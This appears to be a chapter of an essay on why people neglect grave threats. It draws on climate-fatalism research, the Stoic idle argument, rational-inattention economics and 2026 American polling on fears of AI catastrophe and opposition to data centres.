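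Surveys show that people can be pessimistic about climate change without giving up. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 American adults in March 2026, about six in ten expected the world's countries to do too little to avoid the worst effects of climate change. Among Democrats, this share had risen from 51 percent in 2022 to 69 percent. A majority of Americans, and especially of Democrats, also said the federal government was doing too little, which suggests they still thought action could help.

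Fatalists seem to be a minority. Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* reports a 2025 survey of 1,431 Canadians in which 11 to 12 percent believed that climate action no longer matters. On average, Canadians guessed that 42 percent of their compatriots believed this. In a poll of 20,000 people in 27 countries, reported in Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide*, a fifth of those under 35 thought it was too late to fix the climate crisis. The second figure is harder to interpret, because a person can think this and still want to limit the damage.

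### The idle argument

In *De Fato* (On Fate), written soon after the death of Julius Caesar, Cicero set out an ancient argument for doing nothing. You are fated either to recover from an illness or not to recover, the argument goes, and what is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers named this the idle argument because anyone who followed it would never do anything.

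Cicero points out that the argument is no better or worse if we leave out fate and say only that "you will recover" has always been true or always been false. Someone who says that AI will either destroy us or it won't, so there is no use worrying, is reasoning the same way.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He distinguished simple events from complex ones. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it does not follow that he will have him whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Similarly, Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. A patient may likewise be fated to recover by means of a doctor, in which case calling the doctor is as much fated as the recovery. The argument wrongly assumes that if something will happen, it would have happened whatever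 anyone did.

Carneades was not satisfied with this reply. He argued that if earlier causes settle everything, nothing is in our power, but something plainly is, so not everything is fated. The dispute continues, and *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one later version of the idle argument against the Stoics. A determinist may struggle to explain why she should deliberate about calling the doctor if her decision is already settled. But a homeowner worried about a flood does not need to solve that problem. She needs to know whether the damage will happen whatever she does, like Socrates' death on a certain day, or depends on what she does, like Milo's wrestling match, which requires an opponent. She can learn this only from evidence about floods and houses.

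### How much difference an effort makes

Chrysippus' reply carries over to probabilities. Suppose the chance of disaster is p₀ if a person does nothing and p₁ if she makes an effort. The disaster would cost L and the effort costs c. The effort is worthwhile when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

A fatalist believes that acting won't change the probability of disaster (p₀ = p₁), whether that probability is 1 percent or 99 percent. The size of the risk matters only because it limits how much there is to gain by acting. Eliminating a 1 percent risk lowers it by 1 percentage point, while cutting a 90 percent risk to 85 percent lowers it by 5, so it would make sense to spend up to five times as much on the second.

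How large a risk is and how easy it is to reduce are separate questions. Suppose some effort doubles the odds of escaping the disaster.

| Risk before | Odds of escape before | Odds of escape after | Risk after | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 5.3% | 4.7 |
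| 1% | 99 to 1 | 198 to 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 |

On this assumption, the effort achieves about 16 times as much against a 90 percent risk as against a 1 percent risk. It achieves most when neither outcome is close to certain. The top row partly supports the pessimist who wants to stop, because at 99 percent the same effort achieves only about an eighth of what it does at 90 percent. Doubling the odds may also be much harder when few options are left.

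All of this assumes the disaster either happens or doesn't. Climate change comes in degrees, so an effort that fails to stop it can still reduce the harm. Fatalism is therefore harder to defend about climate change than about human extinction.

### Whether climate fatalists do less

Researchers who combined two cross-national surveys, covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, found that people who thought climate change dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it. People who thought it unstoppable were less likely to do either, and the link between perceiving danger and acting also varied with this fatalistic belief. The surveys can't show whether fatalism came before inaction or after it. People who have never done anything about the climate may find it comforting to decide that nothing would have worked.

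The study that Undark describes separates two kinds of doubt among people who believed that climate change was happening: doubt about human willingness ("most people are unwilling to take individual action") and doubt about human power ("you can't fight Mother Nature"). The first kind was associated with more support for climate policy and more willingness to engage in politics, and the second kind with less of both. The distinction is useful, but the second result may have little to do with giving up. People who think that nature controls the climate may doubt that humans are warming it, and so have no reason to support climate policy.

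If hopelessness causes inaction, giving people hope should get them to act. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and climate engagement and found that the type of hope mattered a great deal. Engagement included action, intentions, support for policies and looking for information.

| Type of hope | Link with engagement |
|---|---|
| All measured hope, on average | r = 0.18 |
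| Hope about what one can do oneself | r = 0.40 |
| Hope because climate change is not a problem | r = −0.40 |
| Messages meant to create hope, on average | d = 0.08 |
| Messages suggesting that society can address the problem | d = 0.05, not statistically clear |

The first three rows are correlations, and the last two are experimental effects, which are tiny. Messages about personal efficacy had a somewhat larger effect (0.18), but in only two tests. Hopeful people do more, but making people hopeful hardly changes what they do, perhaps because much of the hope comes from acting.

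Distress differs from fatalism and often goes with more action. Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues (2026) analysed surveys of 2,087 people in Britain in *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*. They measured anxiety by symptoms such as trouble sleeping or concentrating because of climate change. People also rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to support disruptive protests, persuade friends to cut emissions, or join community action. Compared with equally concerned people without anxiety, the mildly anxious scored 0.63 points higher and the highly anxious 1.23 points higher.

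The surveys recorded stated intentions, and the "highly anxious" group included anyone whose average answer was above "rarely", so they provide little evidence about people in real despair. Wolstenholme and colleagues also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. In a study of 32 countries, anxiety was associated with climate activism in 12. In an Australian survey, people who felt anxious or afraid about climate change took less part in collective action.

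Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026), in *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, surveyed 241 people aged 16 to 35 in Britain three times over a year, at six-month intervals. Some were environmental activists or volunteers, and the rest came from the general population. The active group started with more climate distress but also higher wellbeing. Over the first six months, their distress rose by 5.4 points relative to the others on the researchers' scale, while their wellbeing, hope and sense of social connection improved. By the end of the year, their climate distress had fallen below its starting level.

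So people can become more upset and more hopeful at the same time, and carry on. In the Polish interviews in *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, people also described humanity as unable to stop climate change and kept finding reasons for hope. But Thompson and colleagues recruited people who were already active, so anyone who had quit activism because of distress before the study began would have been in the comparison group or not in the study at all.

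### What doomism does to an audience

Many climate advocates worry that doomism makes people give up. Alaina Wood, a sustainability scientist who answers doomers on TikTok, told the BBC that people were abandoning activism because they wondered why they were even trying. Live Science's *Action on climate change faces new threat* presents doomism as helping polluters, and *I have no future* (2025) argues that it undermines action by producing despair.

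There is little evidence that fatalism leads people to do less. In July 2025 the Canadian environmentalist David Suzuki said in an interview that the fight against climate change was lost. About 18 percent of the Canadians in Ross's survey remembered the headline, and 54 percent of those who had come across it discussed it with people around them. They most often reacted with frustration, helplessness and anxiety. Nobody measured whether they then did less, and Ross calls for research on this.

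Research is under way on whether psychological explanations of inaction make people more fatalistic. *Wired to fail?* describes a randomized experiment designed for spring 2026 in which some people read that evolution has left humans badly equipped to respond to distant, abstract threats. Others read about successful climate campaigns or an unrelated topic. If the first text makes people more fatalistic, psychological explanations of inaction may themselves encourage inaction.

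### "Death with Dignity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, is among the most pessimistic writers on AI. On April Fool's Day 2022, he published a post announcing that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. The title and one of the answers in the post were jokes, but the rest was serious, according to a clarification that both men endorsed. The clarification also points out that believing the risk is high is not a strategy.

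Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarizes Yudkowsky's post as three claims. The first is that humanity is very likely doomed, because making advanced AI safe is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. The second is that people should still maximize the log odds of survival, and the third is that the way to do this is to think of it as dying with dignity. Yudkowsky therefore combines a very high estimate of the risk with advice to keep working, which a fatalist would have no reason to give.

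If s is the probability of survival, the log odds are log(s / (1 − s)). They rise whenever s rises, so a person who knows how each option would affect her chances will choose the same one on either scale. The scales differ in how large a gain looks. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent seems like almost nothing as a probability, but it roughly doubles the odds, so on the log scale it is about as large a gain as going from 33 to 50 percent.

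Aiming for a small improvement in the odds of survival might help people who would otherwise give up. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* describes the trap as doing nothing at all when even the best available option will probably fail. For example, a researcher might lie in bed depressed, or spend a technology company's salary on short-term pleasures. People who aim at survival and expect to fail may see no reason to get up, but they can still succeed at improving the odds slightly this week.

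Ladish thinks the framing will have the opposite effect. He finds it depressing and prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from card games that means playing for the few cards that could still win. He accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument but disagrees about which attitude keeps people working. One reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears, noted that other people seemed fine, and asked for guidance on coping.

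Yudkowsky and MIRI did not give up. Soares had written in 2020 that a research effort MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. Readers took Yudkowsky's later call for a shutdown, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, to ask governments for policies that might even include attacking a rogue data centre. By the time of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute had turned to policy and public outreach. One commenter welcomed this, arguing that AI development has to slow down if safety research can't speed up. The book and its publicity followed in 2025, and *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes plans to try more things the institute had never tried before.

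This is consistent, because the book's title and the question that Soares's Harvard audience answered are both conditional. A person can be nearly certain that building such a system would be fatal and still be quite unsure whether anyone will build it. The more certain she is that it would be fatal, the more she gains from preventing anyone from building it.

But famous pessimists are poor evidence about pessimists in general. They are famous because they campaign, and those who gave up have mostly stopped writing. There seem to be no figures on whether people with high estimates of AI risk do more or less about it than others. To find out, researchers would have to ask people how high they think the risk is and how much they think they can influence the outcome, then ask the same people some months later what they had done. The climate results suggest that people's belief in their own influence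 would predict action better than their risk estimates.

### Fatalism as an excuse

Few people think anyone is obliged to do the impossible, so someone who believes she has no influence over a threat can admit it is real without having to change her life. This makes fatalism convenient, much as not knowing the payoffs was convenient in the hidden-payoff game. *Disentangling climate worry and psychological distress* (2026), which uses data on 34,318 people in Britain, found that belief in responsibility was the climate belief most clearly linked with increased distress. Giving up that belief might well be a relief, but the link doesn't show that anyone gives it up for this reason.

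Fatalism is a poor defence against fear, however. A fatalist no longer feels a duty to act but still dreads the threat, whereas a person who denies the danger feels neither. The fatalist may still find some relief in no longer being in suspense, like the patients whose operation was irreversible.

But people who believe they have little influence over a threat are sometimes right. *Exploring Farmers’ Climate Change Perceptions and Adaptation Intentions*, a study from Austria, describes one group of farmers as "climate change fatalists" who avoid the problem. They expected a very hard future, held the government and consumers responsible, and had no intention of adapting. They also said their farms were small, the measures they knew of were ineffective or too expensive for them, and globalization left them no chance of surviving in the long run. Some of this may be an excuse, especially where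 they had not heard of measures that work. But a farmer who says he can't afford irrigation is not avoiding the problem if it's true. Offering to pay for the irrigation would help distinguish an excuse from a real constraint, since a farmer who lacked only the money should accept.

Almost any individual's influence on a threat to everyone is tiny, but that doesn't make it worthless. A campaigner who lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a billion would save about eight lives on average, since there are about eight billion people. She might not be able to do even that, and nobody can measure an effect so small. Her own safety would hardly change either, and some people may leave the work to others for that reason. These free riders are not fatalists if they think that enough people acting together would succeed.

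## Ignoring a threat because attention is costly

A homeowner may leave a flood map unread because she has other things to do that evening, even if she isn't afraid of the map, her neighbours talk freely about floods, and she thinks pumps work. Economists explain this kind of neglect by rational ignorance, which means not learning about something because the expected benefit isn't worth the time and effort, and by the more formal theory of rational inattention.

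### Rational ignorance

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs asked how much a sensible voter would bother to learn about politics. His rule is that people should acquire another piece of information only if they expect the improvement in their decision to outweigh the time and other resources it takes to get it. The rule applies even to free information, because it still takes time.

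A voter gains from information only if it changes her vote and her vote changes the result. In a large electorate, her vote is so unlikely to change the result that even a little time or effort spent on getting informed outweighs the expected gain. Downs points out that this holds however much she would lose if the wrong party won. He concludes that it is irrational for most citizens to inform themselves in order to vote.

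The same reasoning applies to a global threat. In the earlier decision example, finding out about the threat was worth 14 to the woman because she could buy protection. A citizen who reads about AI catastrophe for a month can't buy similar protection. If she also can't influence governments or companies, the reading won't make her safer, and a selfish person in her position could reasonably ignore even a very grave threat.

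Downs thought people would still pick up some information without trying, from talking to friends, reading the newspaper at the barber's or listening to the radio on the way to work. That would be enough for them to learn that some scientists worry about AI, but not enough to judge whether the scientists are right.

He also lists four reasons why a rational person might learn more. She may enjoy being well informed, expect a very close election, want to influence other people's votes, or want to lobby the government. So the theory predicts that campaigners and lobbyists will know more than other people. They probably do, but this only weakly supports the theory, because people who already know a lot about a threat may be more likely to become campaigners.

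### Free riding and the benefit to others

Downs explains why people think good citizens should be well informed even if ignorance is rational. Everyone gains when most voters know which policies serve their interests, because a government then has to follow those policies to stay in office. But each voter gets this benefit whether or not she informs herself, and she can't produce it alone, so she free rides by leaving the work to others.

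Suppose a wall would save each of a village's 1,000 households 20 on average and cost each of them 5. If they all paid, each household would be better off by 15 on average. But if payment is voluntary, one household's 5 barely affects whether the wall gets built, so each is tempted to keep its money. Each household also has little reason to read the engineer's report on whether the wall would work. Downs says that people usually escape this kind of problem by agreeing to let a central agency coerce them all. A tax could fund the wall, but someone would still have to read the report to find out whether the wall would work.

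All of this assumes that people care only about themselves. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan have argued that voting can be worthwhile for someone who cares about the benefit to others. The chance that one vote decides an election shrinks as the electorate grows, but the number of people who would gain from a better government rises, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better party would bring $100 to each of 20 million people. Voting for that party instead of the other is worth a thousandth of a cent to the voter but $200 to the population. If an evening's reading raises her chance of picking the better party from 60 to 70 percent, the reading is worth a tenth of that, or $20. An altruist might think that justifies the evening. Someone who values a stranger's gain a tenth as much as her own would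 count it as only $2, and might skip the reading.

When a threat is to everyone's survival, there is much more to gain, so even a smaller chance of influence could justify some reading. But nobody knows how much a letter about AI policy matters, whereas past elections give some idea of how often one vote might matter. The reading also has to make her judgement more accurate, and on a question that divides experts, one evening of reading might only make her more confident.

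### The price of attention

People can usually learn a little about a subject without studying it fully, by skimming a headline, asking a friend or reading half a page. The economist Christopher Sims developed a theory that allows for this, called rational inattention. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), he assumed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line that can carry only so much at once.

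A common version of the theory replaces the fixed limit with a price for each unit of information. A person then chooses what to learn and what to do so as to maximize

E[u] − λI

where E[u] is her expected payoff, I is the amount of information she processes and λ is its unit cost. The amount of information is measured by what is called mutual information, which is the average reduction in her uncertainty about the world. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, explain that it is proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions she would have to ask. If she acts the same way whatever is true, she needs no information and I is zero.

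The unit cost λ is how much payoff she gives up per unit of information. It is presumably higher for someone who is tired or busy. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) notes that learning may take very little effort when information is clearly organized.

### When a threat drops out of view

In the decision example, protecting herself saves the woman 70 if the threat is real and wastes 30 if it isn't. From Matějka and McKay's solution we can derive the condition under which she should learn nothing and do nothing. For a 20 percent threat, it is

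0.2 × e^(70/λ) + 0.8 × e^(−30/λ) ≤ 1

The left side compares protecting herself with doing nothing in each case, weighted by how likely the case is. When λ is small, the first term is very large, because information takes little attention to get and even a little of it would let her protect herself at the right times. That advantage shrinks as λ rises, and the condition holds once λ exceeds about 96. For a 1 percent threat, the weights are 0.01 and 0.99, and the condition holds once λ exceeds about 16.

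The table shows how often she would protect herself at different costs if she divided her attention in the best possible way.

| Cost of information (λ) | 20% threat: real / not real | 1% threat: real / not real |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99% / 1% | 91% / under 0.1% |
| 20 | 91% / 6% | never / never |
| 50 | 47% / 11% | never / never |
| 100 | never / never | never / never |

(These values of λ are for the natural units in which the formula works. One yes-or-no question with equally likely answers is about 0.69 of a unit, so the two thresholds are about 67 and 11 per question.)

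At a cost of 50, she pays some attention to the 20 percent threat but misses it about half the time. She isn't avoiding information, since she would gladly take more at a lower cost. At the same cost of 50, she ignores the 1 percent threat completely. When the stakes are equal, she stops paying attention to the rarer threat first as the cost rises.

The model may even understate how quickly people stop paying attention to threats as they become rarer. Finding out the truth is worth 14 when the chance of the threat is 20 percent and only 0.7 when it is 1 percent. The value falls by a factor of twenty, but the threshold falls only to about a sixth of its earlier level, because the theory assumes that effort depends on how much uncertainty she removes, and someone who is already 99 percent sure has little left to remove. A real report takes just as long to read when she expects good news. If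 reading it always took effort equal to 1, she would read about the 20 percent threat and skip the report on the 1 percent threat.

A rare threat can still deserve a lot of attention if it is bad enough. If the 1 percent threat would cost her 1,000 instead of 100, and protection still cost 30, she should ignore it only if λ exceeded about 510. Rarity therefore doesn't justify neglecting a catastrophe that people could cheaply prevent. This is much harder to argue when no individual can buy protection against the catastrophe.

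A new option can also make people pay attention. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2016) shows that people in this theory seriously consider only some of their options. Matějka and McKay give an example in which a person always takes a safe option without learning anything. When they add a third option, which is very good in one situation and very bad in the other, it becomes worth finding out which situation she is in. She then sometimes chooses the other original option, which she had always ignored before. Similarly, a homeowner who gets an offer for her house might read the flood map to decide whether to sell, and then decide to buy a pump.

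### How people prepare for rare events

A person who ignores a rare threat may not know what to do when it arrives. In *Lack of preparation for rare events*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018) describe crises in which people who knew they were unprepared made bad decisions, with catastrophic results. Their model, set out in the working paper *Inattention to Rare Events* (2011), has five main assumptions.

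1. Tomorrow will bring either normal times or a rare event, and people know how likely each is.
2. They have to decide today what they would do in each case, because there will be no time to think once the event happens.
3. They don't know the best action in either case, but could work it out from information that is already available.
4. They can process only a limited amount of information in total.
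5. The loss grows with the square of the distance between their action and the best one.

People do best by dividing their attention so that the expected loss from bad decisions in each case, multiplied by the probability of that case, is the same. If a rare event is a thousandth as likely as normal times, the expected loss when it happens is therefore a thousand times as large. So a good record in normal times is little evidence that someone will cope in a crisis.

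Suppose a person can process three bits of information, each enough to answer one yes-or-no question, and has to divide her attention among several cases. She starts out equally unsure about the best action in each case.

| Rare event compared with normal times | Bits spent on the rare event | Bits spent on normal times | Expected loss in the rare event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 as likely, mistakes equally costly | 0.5 | 2.5 | 16 times as large |
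| 1/16 as likely, mistakes 16 times as costly | 1.5 | 1.5 | 16 times as large |
| 1/1,000 as likely, mistakes equally costly | 0 | 3 | 64 times as large |

In the second row, she gives the rare event more attention because mistakes do more harm, but the expected loss there is still 16 times as large. In the last row, she doesn't think about the rare event at all, and the simple rule no longer applies. The thousandfold difference appears only for someone who can process about five bits or more, because anyone with less capacity gives the event no attention.

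Preparing for normal times helps a little in a rare event if the best actions in the two situations are related. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find that it helps much less than one might hope unless those actions are closely related.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's main example is the Fukushima nuclear accident. After an earthquake and tsunami cut the power, the staff needed to vent a reactor, but the emergency manual had no instructions for doing so without electricity. They had to improvise, and failed to prevent an explosion. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt suggest that nobody had written the instructions because a total loss of power was unlikely and the company's managers faced limited liability.

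This shows that the model can explain a disaster after it has happened. A fairer test would include rare events that people did prepare for, such as the engine failures that airline pilots practise for but mostly never experience. The model can accommodate this too, since a pilot's mistakes have very serious consequences and she is on the plane herself.

### When someone else bears the loss

Limited liability caps a decision-maker's losses. In the model, this reduces attention to the rare event even when the cap is the same whether or not the event occurs, provided the protection is not too generous. People are less prepared for the rare event, so their losses are more likely to reach the cap when it happens, and beyond the cap a better plan would benefit someone else. An earlier article by the same two economists, *Information Processing and Limited Liability* (2012), found that people with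 limited liability process less information than people without it, and that the gap is larger in bad times.

The effect can be large. Suppose the woman in the decision example would bear only 40 of the loss of 100 if the threat is real, and strangers would bear the rest. Finding out would then be worth 2 to her instead of 14, and she would ignore the threat once λ exceeded about 6 instead of 96. Her calculation is the same whether the law caps her losses or the victims live somewhere else.

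People who want to act as others do also have less reason to work out the best response to an event that nobody else has thought about. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt show that this effect is stronger for the rare event than for normal times. Contagious denial in Bénabou's model of groupthink would look much the same from outside, but people in that model turn away because the truth is painful. In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model, they give the event less thought because a better plan is less useful if nobody else has one.

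Maćkowiak and Wiederholt also consider a planner who cares about everyone's welfare but has to work with people's limited attention. Under what they call reasonable assumptions, limited liability leads people to prepare too little for rare events, and the planner would want them to prepare more, even at the expense of normal times. So neglect can be sensible for each decision-maker but bad for society, and it could be ruinous if the rare event would kill everyone.

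### Where the theory strains

To ignore a threat sensibly, a person needs a rough idea of its probability, the possible loss and the price of protection. The woman in the example already knows these, but a real person would have to learn them before deciding whether to learn more. A rough guess is often enough, and the information that Downs says people pick up for free may supply one. But a bad guess can keep a person from finding out that it is wrong. Suppose the true risk is 20 percent, the woman thinks it is 1 percent, and λ is 20. She never looks, which leaves her worse off by about 5 on average, even after allowing for the attention she saves.

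The probability of an event is hardest to guess when the event has never happened. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt consider people who don't know the probability and have to learn it from experience. In one of their examples, people start with an estimate of 1 percent. After 100 periods without the event, their estimate falls to 0.5 percent, so they prepare even less. When the event happens, their estimate doubles to about 1 percent and they pay more attention.

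The estimate falls further if people were less confident at the start. With the same initial estimate of 1 percent, the same 100 quiet periods would leave a very confident person at about 0.9 percent and a very unsure one at about 0.09 percent. These two people start with ten times and a tenth of the evidence that Maćkowiak and Wiederholt assume, respectively. Both have reasoned correctly, but they could disagree widely about how much attention the threat seems to deserve. Nobody would be around to revise the estimate after human extinction, although smaller accidents might serve as a warning.

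The theory can also explain too much, because nobody observes λ directly and a theorist can account for any neglect by assuming that attention was costly enough. That assumption is less convincing if the person ignoring a threat spends her evenings reading long articles on subjects that are just as difficult and no more useful to her. She may enjoy those articles, as Downs allows, but then she skips articles about the threat because they are unpleasant or boring, and we also need the explanations based on feelings.

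*Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) mentions several known ways people depart from the standard model's predictions, including responding too little to incentives. The thresholds of 96 and 16 therefore illustrate how the theory works, but they don't predict what a particular person would do. Costly attention alone also can't easily explain why users of the Icelandic banking app looked less as their overdrafts grew, when looking could have saved them money.

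Still, the theory can explain why most people know little about AI catastrophe by assuming only that they have other uses for their time. Inattention would be more worrying among officials and executives, whose decisions could affect the risk. Information is worth much more to someone who can act on it, so if officials and executives also pay no attention, either their attention is very scarce or they expect most of the harm to fall on other people.

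## Public concern about AI catastrophe and its weight in politics

In September 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried that AI might threaten human survival. Yet in one poll after the midterm elections on 3 November, only 1 percent said AI had driven their vote. The September answers measure concern, which people express when a pollster raises a subject. The post-election answers measure salience, or how much weight a subject has in people's attention, talk and votes, where it competes with everything else.

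### How worried Americans say they are

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Two weeks earlier, Public First had surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico, and 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a lower figure from a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, which asked whether extinction was likely.

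| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very concerned | 38% |
| Politico, September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| The Argument, May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

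These results are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could be very concerned and still call it unlikely. The timing is also vague. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that AI could destroy humanity "one day", which might mean in ten years or five hundred.

The September polls followed a burst of alarming news, including warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic that AI could kill everyone. The news may have raised the figures, but general attitudes toward AI hardly changed. In September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March.

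Public First also found this worry when it asked the same questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, between 55 and 65 percent of people in each of the six countries, including America, saw at least a moderate risk. Seventeen percent of Americans chose the most extreme answer, that destruction was almost certain, compared with 12 percent across all six countries.

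The response people prefer depends on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48 percent of Americans wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31 percent wanted to continue. As Irtafax describes the question, the option to pause included the claim that AI is already advanced enough, so someone who was just tired of new features could have chosen it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing down to stopping.

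Support for regulation was even broader. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed this. But agreeing with a policy in a survey takes no effort, so it is weak evidence of what a person would give up to get it.

### How much AI counted in the midterms

The Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in October how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. Forty-four percent called AI very important, which put it eleventh, two places above environment and climate policy at 41 percent. The economy came first at 84 percent. AI ranked ninth among supporters of Democratic candidates for Congress (54 percent) and twelfth among supporters of Republican candidates (34 percent).

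Voters readily rate issues "very important", and the average voter gave that rating to about eight of the 16 issues, going by the sum of Pew's results. AI does much worse when people have to choose between issues or name one themselves.

- In The Argument's poll, 6 percent put AI among their top two issues.
- When Pew asked voters to name issues in their own words, government ethics came second with 9 percent, according to Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026). AI therefore can't have scored higher than that.
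- After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI was the lowest-ranked of the options it offered for what drove people's vote, at 1 percent. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, gave the figure at a webinar reported by Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

Vanguard also reports a September poll by Emerson that listed AI regulation among the most important factors in how people vote. People tend to rate an issue as more important when a poll names it than when they have to bring it up themselves. Neither method is wrong, but a candidate choosing what to put in a single television advertisement would learn more from the rankings.

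In spring 2026, few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most, and 6 percent included AI or data centres, compared with 93 percent who included inflation and the cost of living.

All these figures cover AI as a whole, including jobs, chatbots and electricity prices. The share of people who voted because they feared an AI catastrophe must be smaller still, and no pollster seems to have measured it.

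### The vote against data centres

Other results from the same election make AI look much more important. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote and another 33 percent said they were a "major" factor. Voters also voted against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concluded from the exit polls that data centres were a top issue for a majority.

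That overstates the result, because an issue can be a major factor without being anyone's top issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes "AI data centers" as a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue.

The local votes are stronger evidence because they were real decisions, but they may overstate national opposition, since towns are more likely to hold them when many residents already object to a project. One of the measures, in Kansas, was about battery storage rather than data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

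Researchers writing in Talking Points Memo surveyed 1,000 Americans in August and asked them to explain their views in their own words. Sixty-five percent opposed data centres in their communities, mostly for reasons that had little to do with extinction.

| Reason given | Share |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Harm to quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and the industry | 13% |
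| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Even the 13 percent who distrusted AI or the industry may not have feared a catastrophe. The only one the researchers quote wanted AI to be better regulated and proven safe before companies deployed it on a massive scale.

How pollsters ask for reasons matters as much here as it does for voting issues. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 65 percent of people also opposed a local data centre, but Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 72 percent cited electricity costs and 64 percent cited water use. Respondents could evidently give several reasons, and probably chose them from a list. If the list had included human extinction, many might have chosen that too.

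Opposition to data centres is nevertheless linked to attitudes to AI. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Some people may object to data centres partly because they are the only piece of the AI industry they can vote on. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the webinar that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control."

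AI now carries weight in American elections, if AI includes data centres. Politicians behaved as though it did. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but during the campaign he announced a halt to new data-centre permits. He still lost the election. AI catastrophe still seems to carry little weight, as hardly anyone appears to have based their vote on it.

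### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other worries

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading false information or discriminating against job applicants. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

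The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms. People were also much more worried about present harms than about extinction, which is roughly consistent with the September polls. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing so on their own. The comparison is loose, because people who worry about misuse might be thinking of either fraud or someone building a biological weapon.

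The experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, in which hearing about extinction makes people care less about everything else. They don't rule out a second version, in which extinction displaces discrimination in the news and in legislatures. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so this could happen even if no reader's concern about discrimination fell. To test that, researchers would need to follow news coverage and legislation over time.

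### What worried people do

People's behaviour is a better guide to salience than their ratings, but there is little data on what people do because they fear AI. The clearest figures are on chatbot use. The March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 80 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general and 51 percent used it for research. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* adds that only 27 percent had never used it. At least 53 percent of adults were therefore concerned about AI and had used it.

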